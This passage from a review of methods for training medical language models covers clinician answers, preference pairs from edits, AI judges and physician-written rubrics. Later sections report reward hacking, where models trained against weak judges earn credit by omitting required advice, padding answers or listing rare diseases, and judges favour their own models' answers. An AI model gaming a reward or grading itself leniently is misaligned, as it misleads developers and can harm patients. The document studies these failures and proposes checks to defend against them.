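Published timings of writing answers and choosing between them come from different tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds on average, but the answers averaged only 90 characters, or about 15 words. At that pace, writing a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes, compared with two and a half minutes to read two such answers. The 17 minutes is probably too high, because some of the 52 seconds went on reading the question, but just typing 300 words at 40 words a minute takes seven and a half minutes. At $100 an hour, typing one answer would cost $12.50 and reading two would cost about $4.

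The gap narrows when most of the work is reading a patient's record. In Jeong and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners compared pairs of hospital summaries to judge which was more faithful to the notes. They spent 30 hours on 90 comparisons, or 20 minutes per comparison. A clinician writing a summary would have to read the same notes.

Answers that doctors write quickly are also poor examples to train on. Sharma and colleagues had other surgeons in the group rate the answers without knowing how each was produced. The raters found the answers written from scratch less accurate, less complete and more likely to cause harm than GPT-4o drafts that a surgeon had checked and could edit. A developer who wants full answers therefore has to pay doctors to spend more time on a reply than they usually do.

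### Adding wrong answers to the training data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can show a model what to avoid, and the most useful medical comparison of SFT with and without it comes from Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They took two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and first fine-tuned each with SFT. They then continued from the best SFT version with DPO, using the same prompts and correct answers plus a rejected answer for each. The tasks were:

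- **Classification:** deciding whether a short case described a urinary tract infection or only white blood cells in the urine. GPT-4 wrote the cases, three doctors edited them, and 300 went into training.
- **Clinical reasoning:** answering licensing exam questions about diagnosis and treatment without seeing the options. Training used 4,095 questions, and at least two doctors graded each test answer.
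- **Triage:** deciding whether a patient's message was urgent, and whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer it. One physician labelled the messages, which came from Stanford's clinics, and 1,300 went into training.
- **Summarization:** condensing an invented discharge note into two or three sentences, with 4,500 training examples.

The table shows each model's score before training, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses true cases or raises false alarms.

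| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (F1) | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning (correct) | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Who should answer (F1) | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Urgency (F1) | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Summaries (1 to 5) | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |

(For Mistral's SFT score on who should answer, the paper gives 0.52 in one place and 0.58 in another.)

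SFT was enough for the urinary task, which follows an explicit rule. DPO helped most on tasks where the rule was harder to state. DPO improved Llama 3 but not Mistral on the urgency task, where a mistake is most dangerous.

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while contrasting good and bad answers gives the model a deeper grasp of the task. They didn't test this, and their triage result shows that the rejected answers needn't add any information. Each message could go to either a physician or a medical assistant, so the rejected answer was always the other option and could be filled in from the correct label. Llama 3's gain from 0.58 to 0.74 must therefore have come from a training method that made better use of the same labels.

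No clinician had to compare two responses to produce the rejected answers. For the exam questions they were wrong options picked at random, and for the summaries they came from an older model, Llama 2. A developer who already has correct answers can therefore try DPO for little more than the cost of computing, which is far less than the cost of clinicians' time. DPO took two to four times as much computing as SFT. On a single graphics processor, 1,000 training steps on the summaries took 160 minutes with DPO and 50 with SFT.

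But we can't learn from this study what clinicians' own preferences would add. A random wrong option is usually plainly wrong, while the answer a doctor rejects may be only slightly worse than the one she chooses. The summary scores are the weakest evidence, because GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and then graded the results, so the models may just have learned to write like GPT-4. Both models are also small and old. Current models have much less to gain on the reasoning task, because they already do well on questions like those on licensing exams. The results matter most to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

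### Small sets of expert answers

Google's Med-PaLM was an early attempt to tune a medical model with very few expert answers. According to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), five clinicians in the United States and Britain wrote example answers to randomly chosen health questions and discarded the questions they couldn't answer well, which left 40 examples. Full fine-tuning of the 540-billion-parameter model would have needed much more computing and more examples, so the researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a "soft prompt", a short sequence of learned numbers placed before every question. A panel of clinicians judged that 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% for the model before tuning and 92.9% for answers by clinicians.

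Forty answers can't contain much medicine, so the tuning probably taught the model how to present what it already knew. When filtering, the clinicians tended to drop questions if the information needed to answer them wasn't known, which removed good opportunities to show the model how to say that something isn't known.

A much larger set of examples helped a newer model less. Before turning to criteria, Lyu and colleagues tested SFT on HealthBench, using 3,000 of its questions for training and holding back 2,000. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each training question, guided by HealthBench's grading criteria, a model's draft and a physician's ideal answer. Training Qwen3 4B on these 9,000 answers raised its score on the training questions from 41.3% to about 52%, with nearly all of the gain in the first pass through the data. Its score on the held-out questions went up and down without lasting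 improvement.

The two results are compatible if SFT mainly teaches presentation. Med-PaLM started from a model that wrote poor long answers, whereas Qwen3 4B had already been trained extensively to answer questions and had less left to learn about presentation.

It's unclear how far the ClinAlign result applies to answers written entirely by experts. GPT-5.1 wrote ClinAlign's answers to satisfy criteria specific to each question, so they probably contained many details that earned points on that question but were useless on others. Physicians writing freely might produce fewer such details and more general habits, or their differences in style might make their answers harder to learn from. Lyu and colleagues had the physicians' ideal answers and could have trained on those directly for comparison. They also tried only one small model. Reinforcement learning against physician-edited criteria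 later raised the same model's HealthBench score from 40.6% to 51.0%, but it used more than twice as many questions, so the difference in scores may not be due to the method alone.

Some developers add machine-generated examples to a small expert dataset. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on expert-curated cases mixed with about 117,000 automatically generated ones. The expert cases keep the model close to the triage guideline, and the generated ones add variety. The model may also learn any mistake the generator makes consistently, and the expert cases may be too few to correct it.

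Fine-tuning on large numbers of real replies doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on 144,000 replies that clinicians at an American hospital had sent to patients. They compared the models' drafts with replies by paid clinicians who had time to write well. Their score combines how much of the draft the clinician could keep with how much of the clinician's reply the draft already covers, with 1 being a perfect match. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.10 to 0.14 on real messages and from 0.16 to 0.18 on partly synthetic ones.

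Two components of the score moved in opposite directions on real messages. The usable share of the draft rose from 7% to 15%, but the share of the clinician's reply that it covered fell from 26% to 16%. The models learned to include less unwanted material but also left out more of what the clinician wanted to say. The result was poor partly because the clinicians who wrote the training replies were under time pressure and those who wrote the test replies were not. Two good doctors may also answer the same message differently, so no model could score close to 1. DPO on pairs made by AI agents that improved replies one theme at a time scored 0.14 and 0.20, little better than SFT. The models were particularly poor at asking patients the questions a clinician would ask.

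### Turning routine corrections into preference pairs

When a clinician corrects a model's draft before signing a note or sending a message, the software keeps both versions. A developer can use them as a preference pair, with the draft as the rejected answer and the final text as the chosen one. Wang and colleagues' internists had to spend time making such corrections to build LLaMA-Clinic, but these come from routine care. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports that three months of messaging at Stanford produced 146,681 sets of a patient's message, an AI draft and the clinician's final reply. That is about seven times the number of preference labels that ClinAlign's physicians supplied.

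In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) trained on edits that doctors and scribes had made for their own use, without instructions from the researchers. They had 215 edited clinic notes, which a model had drafted from recorded visits, and used 70 of them, from seven physicians, for training.

Edits cause a problem for DPO because most of the text stays the same. In these notes, clinicians changed only about 6% of the tokens. In one example, the draft read "chest pain" when the patient had said he had none, and the corrected note read "Denies chest pain". DPO raises the probability of the whole corrected note and lowers that of the whole draft, so it trains the model both toward and away from the words "chest pain". *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) gives the same reason for avoiding DPO when two summaries barely differ.

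Yao and colleagues' alternative, called SALT, lines up the two versions and treats each token according to what the clinician did with it. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = -w_K \sum_{t \in K} \log p_t \;-\; w_A \sum_{t \in A} \log p_t \;-\; w_D \sum_{t \in D} \log(1 - p_t)$$

K, A and D are the tokens that the clinician kept, added and deleted. The model gives token t the probability p_t, based on the conversation and the text so far, and the weights w set how much each group counts. With a weight of 1, a deleted word adds 2.30 to the loss if its probability is still 0.9, but only 0.11 if its probability is 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the mistakes the model is still likely to repeat.

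In a test on GPT-2, a very small model, SALT did better than both SFT and DPO. On METEOR, which measures word overlap with the corrected notes, SFT scored 0.292, DPO 0.301 and SALT 0.320. DPO did better than SFT on some measures and worse on others, and its results depended on β. Word overlap measures clinical quality poorly, and for privacy reasons nobody outside the product's normal use rated the corrected notes. The argument for treating tokens separately is sound, but the method needs testing on larger models with clinicians as judges.

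Training on a few recent edits can also make a model worse at what it learned earlier. SFT on the corrected notes lowered another small model's word overlap (ROUGE-1) with the original type of note from 36.1 to 34.3. Yao and colleagues raised it to 36.3 by mixing in one older example for every two new ones and applying SALT to both.

### Edits that contain information the model never had

The most serious problem with edits, which also affects discharge summaries written from scratch, is that they can contain information the model didn't have. A clinician may add a blood result that arrived after the model wrote its draft, or something she noticed during the examination. These additions improve the note, but a model trained on the draft and the edited version learns to make up details like these.

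Jeong and colleagues looked for such additions in notes from 30,000 visits, which a commercial product had drafted and clinicians had edited. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one edit with no support in the model's inputs. One of the researchers checked 20 flagged notes and agreed with 80% of the flags, so an estimated 46% of all the notes contained such an edit. Because the researcher checked only 20, the true share could easily be anywhere from about a third to a half, and even a third would be too many to ignore.

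The researchers couldn't publish real edits, so they built an artificial set to test the effect on training. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays from a public database, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for the same stay. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its edited summaries. After training, Qwen 2.5 7B's summaries shared more medical terms with the clinicians' summaries, with the overlap score rising from 0.25 to 0.38, but their accuracy against the patient's notes fell from 3.4 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. Measuring only resemblance to the clinicians' text would have missed this loss of accuracy and made the training look successful.

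The remedy was to have GPT-5.5 undo unsupported edits before training. It split each pair into separate edits, checked each edit against the notes, and restored the draft's wording where the notes didn't support a clinical change. After training on these filtered summaries, Qwen kept nearly all of its gain in overlap (0.37), and its accuracy was 3.3, close to its starting level. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and judged the original model more faithful than the one trained on raw edits in eight cases, but more faithful than the one trained on filtered edits in only one.

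The experiment may exaggerate the harm from real edits. GPT-5.5's changes lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, while the clinicians in Yao and colleagues' study changed very little of each note. Some notes may also be missing from the database, which would make accurate additions look unsupported. But the same mechanism applies to short edits, and a single invented potassium level can hurt a patient.

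Filtering also discards evidence of what the draft lacked. If doctors keep adding blood results, it may be better in the long term to give the model access to those results, or to train it to leave a marked gap for the doctor to fill.

### Overlooked errors and personal style

Clinicians don't necessarily approve of the drafts they leave unedited. In Sharma and colleagues' study, surgeons who could change the text directly edited only 34 of 144 drafts. One admitted that he had left in advice to wait one week before washing hair because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks. Edited answers took about 50 seconds each, almost as long as writing from scratch. The study's averages imply that unedited answers took about 21 seconds, enough time to read the question and some 60 words of draft once.

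Errors that clinicians overlook affect the training methods differently. SFT on the final text reinforces them, and so does SALT, because it rewards every word the clinician kept. In DPO, an overlooked error appears in both the chosen and the rejected version, so its effects largely cancel out and the model remains about as likely to make the error. None of these methods corrects errors that busy clinicians routinely leave in. To find such errors, a developer could pay a few clinicians to check a random sample of unedited drafts without time pressure.

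Most edits don't correct errors. When the surgeons changed a draft, directly or by instructing the model, they deleted unneeded detail 63 times, added information 43 times, often about local practice, and corrected wrong or ambiguous statements only 27 times. Training on all of these edits would teach a model mainly to be brief and to follow one hospital's customs. The hospital may want this, but it could make the model's answers wrong for patients elsewhere.

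Yao and colleagues warn that an edit doesn't show whether the clinician was fixing a mistake or following her own taste. When Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 make this distinction, it matched the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on 16. Removing the supposedly personal edits made two of the three models' summaries less like clinicians' summaries, so the filter probably discarded useful corrections too.

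Seegmiller and colleagues argue for adapting models to individual clinicians, which would make personal edits useful rather than noisy. This would probably save doctors some editing, but it would also preserve differences in their advice. One of Sharma and colleagues' surgeons said that some colleagues tell patients to come back the day after surgery and others a week later, whereas a hospital would want them all to give the same advice. A reasonable compromise would be to let each doctor's edits shape the wording and layout of her drafts and let the hospital decide the clinical content.

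### Consent

Patients send messages to get care, and few would expect a company to train a commercial model on those messages. Savage and colleagues cite this as a reason they relied largely on synthetic data. They also used real messages from Stanford, with approval from the university's ethics board, but removed identifying details and didn't release the models they trained on them. Yao and colleagues used 63,000 recorded conversations for their original model, all from patients who had consented. Clinicians have an interest too, because a company that trains on their edits gets expert labelling it would otherwise have to buy.

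Patient privacy makes this kind of training hard for outsiders to check. Companies that sell note-taking software hold the largest collections of real edits and can't simply publish them, so Jeong and colleagues had to simulate theirs. A hospital that buys such a product can still ask whether the company trains on its clinicians' edits, and how it removes added information that wasn't available to the model.

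## Language models as substitutes for clinician judges

Clinicians' edits are cheap training data, but they exist only where clinicians already use a model's drafts. A language model can compare two answers at any time, in any specialty, for less than a cent. Many medical models have learned from this kind of AI feedback. For example, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-Clinic on it before their internists chose between notes.

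Developers can prompt a general model to choose or score answers, train a reward model on that model's labels, or train a judge model on physicians' grades. With these methods, clinicians don't have to label every answer, but someone still has to check the labels or provide the grades used to train the judge.

### Prompting a general model to judge

In the simplest design, the developer gives a general model instructions describing a good answer, the patient's question and two or more candidate answers. The model's choices become preference pairs, which can then be used to train another model through DPO. *Hippocrates* (2024) describes an early medical example in which each question had three answers, one each from a doctor, ChatGPT and the medical chatbot ChatDoctor. GPT-4's labelling cost $120 for a finished dataset of 15,258 samples, or less than a cent per label. Doctors only checked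 the labels. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.38 between GPT-4 and one doctor, 0.67 between GPT-4 and another, and 0.42 between the two doctors.

The judge can also score each answer separately. *UltraMedical* (2024) used GPT-4 to score answers from several models, then turned the scores into preference pairs. The project cost about $20,000, including generating the questions and answers. Three people with experience in biomedical research checked the pairs used to test reward models.

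Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RGPO*, had a model write five chains of reasoning for each medical question. Language models scored each chain for coverage, factual accuracy and redundancy, and the researchers converted the scores to numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplied them:

$$\text{score} = p_{\text{coverage}} \cdot p_{\text{accuracy}} \cdot (1 - p_{\text{redundancy}})$$

Because of the multiplication, a chain with almost no factual accuracy scores close to zero, no matter how complete it is. The researchers dropped the worst chain and trained the model on the ranking of the other four.

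A judge can also work inside reinforcement learning. In *MedUPS* (2026), DeepSeek-Chat grades each answer that the model writes during GRPO. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four qualities, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{3\,s_{\text{correct}} + s_{\text{specific}} + 2\,s_{\text{grounded}} + s_{\text{complete}}}{14}$$

Because the scores are added rather than multiplied, a wrong answer can still earn 6 of the 14 points if it has the right level of detail and invents no findings. The developers chose the weights in advance and didn't test any others. Clinicians contribute to this design through the case itself, because the judge compares each answer with what happened next in the case.

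Clinicians could hardly grade every answer a model produces during training. A run with 10,000 questions, eight answers to each and five passes through the data needs 400,000 grades. At a minute per grade, that is about 6,700 hours, and training would have to wait for the grades.

### Training a reward model on AI labels

A developer can instead have the general model label a fixed set of answers once, then train a reward model on those labels. *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (2023) describes this method for a Chinese medical chatbot. The fine-tuned chatbot wrote several answers to each real question, a language model scored them, and the scored pairs were used to train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

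Google used AI labels to help train the reward model for a system for managing long-term illness. The training data included 191 pairs of explanations of exam answers and 65 pairs of record summaries, which a language model had scored from 1 to 7 (*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, 2025).

A reward model is usually much cheaper to run than a large judge, but it adds its own errors to the judge's. Suppose the judge agrees with the clinician on 80% of pairs and the reward model agrees with the judge on 85%. If their errors are independent, the reward model agrees with the clinician on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 71% of pairs. The real figure may be higher because random labelling errors partly cancel out in training, but the reward model learns consistent errors as if they were correct. This design doesn't require a clinician, so a developer has to add a check deliberately.

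### Training a judge on physicians' grades

Clinicians have more work to do when the judge model is trained on their decisions. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians decided whether models' answers to Chinese medical cases met criteria written for each case. The researchers used 52,209 of these decisions to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The fine-tuned model receives the case, an answer and one criterion, and replies "true" or "false" with a short reason. The researchers built it to evaluate models, but a developer could use the share of criteria it marks as met as a reward.

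*MentalHospital* (2026) describes a way to use less specialist time. Its psychiatric judge first learns without specialists, then produces five candidate scores for each case. Where the judge's confidence is low, specialists' judgments determine which scores are preferred and which are rejected, and DPO trains the judge on those pairs. The risk is that specialists never see the cases that the judge gets wrong with high confidence.

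### How closely judges match physicians

The most common test of a language model as a medical judge compares its grades with physicians' grades from HealthBench. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested GPT-4.1 on 3,000 of these grades before using it to assess Google's AI summaries. Its macro-F1 against the physicians' grades was 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians.

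Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the criteria that an answer meets and those it fails. For the "met" criteria,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the criteria that both judge and physician mark as met, FP those that only the judge marks as met, and FN those that only the physician does. The same formula gives a score for "not met", and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Suppose physicians mark 77 of 100 criteria as met. A judge that passes every criterion agrees with them 77% of the time, but its F1 score is 0.87 for met criteria and 0 for failed ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. A better judge passes 67 of the 77 met criteria, but also 10 of the 23 failed ones. Its macro-F1 is 0.72, slightly above GPT-4.1's. A judge can therefore match physicians about as well as they match each other and still be a poor safety check.

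*ClinConsensus* provides the best evidence that training on physicians' grades improves a judge. The researchers compared three judges with two groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly senior doctors, on 82,500 decisions. The trained judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.844 against the first group and 0.808 against the second. The same model without this training reached 0.782 and 0.771, and GPT-5.1 reached 0.779 and 0.738. The two groups of physicians averaged 0.772 when compared with each other across the 11 models whose answers they graded.

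The trained judge probably did better than that because it had learned the average of many physicians' habits, which is closer to either group than one physician's decision is. The researchers also split training and test data by model rather than by case, so the judge may have already learned how physicians apply the same criteria to the same patients and could do worse on new cases.

GPT-5.1 scored lower partly because it was stricter, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the physicians. GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same question, so a judge that takes the same amount off every answer does no harm, but one that is lenient towards one kind of answer does.

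The best general model agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other when it had a reference answer to check against. In the German exam study, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.694 against the consensus of all ten, and the other eight model judges scored between 0.33 and 0.62. The best panel of five judges scored 0.695, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers picked the panel using the same questions it was scored on.

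Model judges have done much worse on medical images. For *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three general practitioners compared pairs of answers to 1,026 questions about images, on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and completeness. Random guessing would match the doctors about half the time. OpenAI's o1 matched them 68.9% of the time, and five models built for medicine averaged about 55%, so training a model on medicine did not make it a good judge. Fine-tuning a small judge on a larger model's output raised its agreement with the doctors from 52.2% to 57.5%, compared with 65.3% for the larger model. These models are now old, and the researchers chose difficult questions, so current judges probably do better.

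Zheng and colleagues tested whether language-model judges could find planted mistakes in chains of medical reasoning. GPT-5.4 was the best of 20 prompted models, with a macro-F1 of 0.754. A Qwen3-8B judge trained on physician-reviewed examples reached 0.866, but it had the advantage of having seen the same kinds of planted mistakes in training. The judges also differed greatly in the kinds of errors they made, which the overall scores don't show. The prompted model QwQ-32B caught 86% of the wrong steps in the flawed chains but accepted only 16% of the correct ones.

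Zheng and colleagues built the test in a way that may make language models look better than they are. They accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they excluded 1,600 candidate questions whose corrections failed this vote. Some of those physicians may have been wrong, but the rule also removes cases in which a physician noticed something the models missed, which is where a clinician is most useful as a judge.

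| What the judge decided | Judge | Match with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer meets a criterion (Agnoli and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Macro-F1 0.71 | Macro-F1 0.68 |
| Whether an answer meets a criterion (*ClinConsensus*) | GPT-5.1 | Macro-F1 0.78 and 0.74 | Macro-F1 0.77 |
| Whether an answer meets a criterion (*ClinConsensus*) | Trained Qwen3-8B | Macro-F1 0.84 and 0.81 | Macro-F1 0.77 |
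| Whether an exam answer is correct (Philipp and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | Kappa 0.69 | Kappa 0.71 |
| Which answer is better (*Hippocrates*) | GPT-4 | Kappa 0.38 and 0.67 | Kappa 0.42 |
| Which answer about an image is better (Ding and colleagues) | o1 | 69% | Not comparable |
| Which reasoning steps are wrong (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Macro-F1 0.75 | Kappa 0.69 |

### Familiar answers and forced guesses

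A language model judge can agree well with physicians overall and still favour its own answers or those of related models. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families marked the same answers correct. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured answers from another model in their own family, by 4 to 12 points.

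The most likely cause is that the judge makes the same errors as the model it grades. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will write that dose and then approve it when it grades the answer. A developer who trains a model with a judge from the same family therefore risks reinforcing the mistakes the two models share. A judge from another family reduces this risk, but it won't catch errors that most models learned from the same textbooks and web pages. Shared errors could also explain why the panel of five judges was no better than the best judge alone.

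Physicians in the German study could abstain if they lacked the expertise to grade an answer. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on no more than about 0.5% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. When such a judge supplies the reward, a guess about an unfamiliar disease counts as much as a well-founded grade. A developer could have the judge grade each answer several times and ignore the reward when the grades conflict, but this wouldn't detect a mistake the judge makes every time.

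### Which judge to choose

In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) compared language-model judges with two kinds of clinician. They had trained an 8-billion-parameter model to advise on hospital patients. Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors compared its answers with those of other models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Five language models judged the same pairs, and the researchers counted how often each one matched the choice both clinicians had made.

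Qwen3-32B matched the family doctors best, at 85.7%, and MedGemma-27B matched the surgeons best, at 78.4%. GPT-5 came last for both groups, at 69.2% and 43.2%, partly because it always chose its own answer over CLR-voyance's.

The surgeons' results are less informative than they look because the surgeons preferred CLR-voyance to each rival in 86% to 94% of comparisons, so a judge that always picked it would have matched them well. No judge's kappa with the surgeons, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.05. The results show that GPT-5 was a poor judge of its own answers, but they don't show that MedGemma-27B is competent in spinal surgery.

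Answer length probably explains much of the difference between the two specialties. CLR-voyance's answers averaged about 8,300 characters and GPT-5's about 3,000. The surgeons wanted every possibility listed, because missing one could be negligent. The family doctors wanted the answer first and thought exhaustive testing wasted resources, and they chose CLR-voyance over GPT-5 only 48% of the time. A language model judge that always favors long answers would therefore misrepresent what the family doctors want, even if it matched the surgeons' preferences.

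The choice of judge mattered much less for narrower questions. When the judges decided whether an answer met individual criteria that clinicians had reviewed, they agreed with the clinicians 74% to 78% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.4 for every judge. This suggests that developers should focus more on giving the judge specific criteria than on finding the best judge.

### When a model trains against the judge

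A language model judge's agreement with clinicians on a fixed set of answers doesn't predict how it will perform in training, where the model being trained can exploit any weakness in the judge through reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small model on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more to run. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and counted a credit as wrong if a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected it. The share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

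The scores given by the weak judge kept rising, but the model trained with it peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the stronger judge on 92%. A judge can therefore look acceptable on a fixed set of answers and still be easy for a model to exploit.

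Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited points that the answer only implied, and accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. For example, a criterion might require an answer to tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and not to drive. If a judge gives full credit for the first instruction alone, the model learns that it can omit the second.

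The panel consisted of three language models, so it could not detect errors that all of them shared with the training judge. For both judges, the true share of wrong credits may therefore be higher than the panel found.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that developers can measure without a panel. They had the model write answers given the criteria, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the criteria. That probability should rise as the model learns what the criteria require. It peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but not to tell whether the answers are safe.

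In *ConRub-Med* (2026), medical models trained with yes-or-no grades earned higher rewards than those trained with three possible grades (0.78 to 0.80 compared with 0.75), but lower average scores on medical tests (49.3 compared with 51.5). They probably exploited the grading by writing longer answers, which earn credit for touching on more criteria even if some of the additions are invented. This bias towards length can be avoided, however. When the same project broke ties with a judge that compared each pair of answers in both orders, longer and shorter answers each won 60 times.

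*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learned to add rare diseases to every case to earn points. A chatbot that did this would frighten patients and lead to needless tests. The judge also favoured vague diagnoses, which match many diseases. To discourage these, the researchers added a penalty that removes the reward for any diagnosis that fits most of the alternatives the doctors in the original case had considered.

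Missing information is harder for a judge to notice than a false statement. Zheng and colleagues' trained judge caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 69% of missing safety checks and 53% of missing prerequisites. A model trained against this judge could often recommend penicillin without first asking about allergies and not be penalized. Including examples of missing safety checks in the judge's training data, in place of the same number of other examples, raised its detection of them by about 20 percentage points. It also raised the share of sound reasoning chains that the judge wrongly flagged by about 1.6 points, which seems a good tradeoff.

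### No direct comparison of clinician and AI labels

No published experiment appears to have compared a medical model trained on clinicians' labels with an otherwise identical one trained on AI labels for the same answers. The claim that AI feedback can replace clinicians is therefore based on measures of agreement between AI judges and clinicians, which are poor predictors of training results.

The closest controlled experiment is Ye and colleagues' comparison of original and recomputed medical risk scores. Both sets relied on language models, and the recomputed set came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search and code execution. The experiment therefore shows that careful AI labels can be much better than careless ones, but not whether clinicians' labels would have been better still.

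Zheng and colleagues compared training data with and without physicians' corrections, though for a judge rather than a model that answers patients. Physician review raised the share of wrong steps that the judge caught from 70% to 77% and cut the share of sound chains that it wrongly flagged from 5.6% to 2.1%. The overall score rose by only 1.7 points, so a developer who looked only at that score might have decided that physician review wasn't worth the cost.

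The missing experiment, which would compare a model trained on physicians' labels with one trained on AI labels, would be cheap. ClinAlign's physicians have already labelled 7,034 pairs of answers, and AI labels for the same pairs would cost about $55 at the price in *Hippocrates*. The main expense would be paying other clinicians to compare the two models blind, on a test with enough emergencies to reveal a difference in safety.

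### How many cases clinicians must check

A developer who relies on a judge needs to know how often clinicians agree with it. The number of cases they must check is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p\,(1-p)}{e^2}$$

where p is the expected agreement rate and e is the margin of error, with 95% confidence. For agreement of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 246. At ClinAlign's pace of 5.4 minutes per case and $100 an hour, one check of each case takes 22 hours and costs about $2,200.

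That result applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. Separate figures for 26 specialties would need 6,396 cases, 576 hours and about $58,000. The developer should also repeat the check as the model changes, because a judge that graded the old answers well may miss new faults.

One physician's opinion per case may not be enough either. By the simple estimate from ClinAlign's votes, a single physician picks the better answer about 82% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with that physician only about 82% of the time. A judge with 80% agreement could be excellent, or it could be mediocre and share the physician's biases. Having three physicians check each case makes the standard more reliable but triples the cost.

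Testing a judge on rare dangers is much more expensive. If one answer in 1,000 contains a particular danger, clinicians have to read about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To measure how often the judge catches it to within five percentage points, they would need 246 examples of the danger. Finding that many in a random sample would require reading about 246,000 answers, which would take about 22,000 hours and cost $2.2 million.

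Deliberately collecting dangerous answers, either from incident reports or by having clinicians write them, is far cheaper. A set of 246 costs about as much to check as an ordinary sample. If the judge catches all of them, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1.2% of similar answers. But the result covers only dangers someone thought to include. The set needs difficult cases as well as obvious ones, because ChatGPT Health caught every textbook emergency in its triage test but still told patients with worsening asthma to wait at home.

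### Cheaper judges and the cost of checking them

GPT-4's labels in *Hippocrates* cost about 0.8 cents each, compared with $2.16 for each of ClinAlign's examples. The gap has probably widened since, because language models get cheaper in a way that clinicians' time doesn't. If the price of a given level of performance fell tenfold a year, for example, the $120 labelling job would cost $12 after one year and $1.20 after two.

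Having clinicians check 246 cases costs $2,200, about 18 times as much as GPT-4's labels for the whole *Hippocrates* dataset. As the labels become almost free, these checks make up nearly all of the remaining cost of AI feedback. A developer who skips them saves money but loses the step that shows whether the labels are any good. Lower prices also weaken the case for cheap judges. Mahmoud and colleagues note that developers often choose weak judges partly because strong ones cost more to run, and their experiment shows how much that choice can harm training.

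## Scoring answers against criteria written by physicians

A physician can write a rubric listing what a good answer must include and avoid, which gives a judge model specific criteria to check in any number of answers. Shah and colleagues' clinicians took 17.7 minutes per rubric, a rate of about three an hour. If a GRPO run passes through the questions five times and generates eight answers to each question per pass, the judge can score 120 answers with those three rubrics. A physician who spent the same hour comparing pairs of answers, at three minutes a pair, would cover 40 answers, all written before training began.

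### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion carries points, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the usual reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

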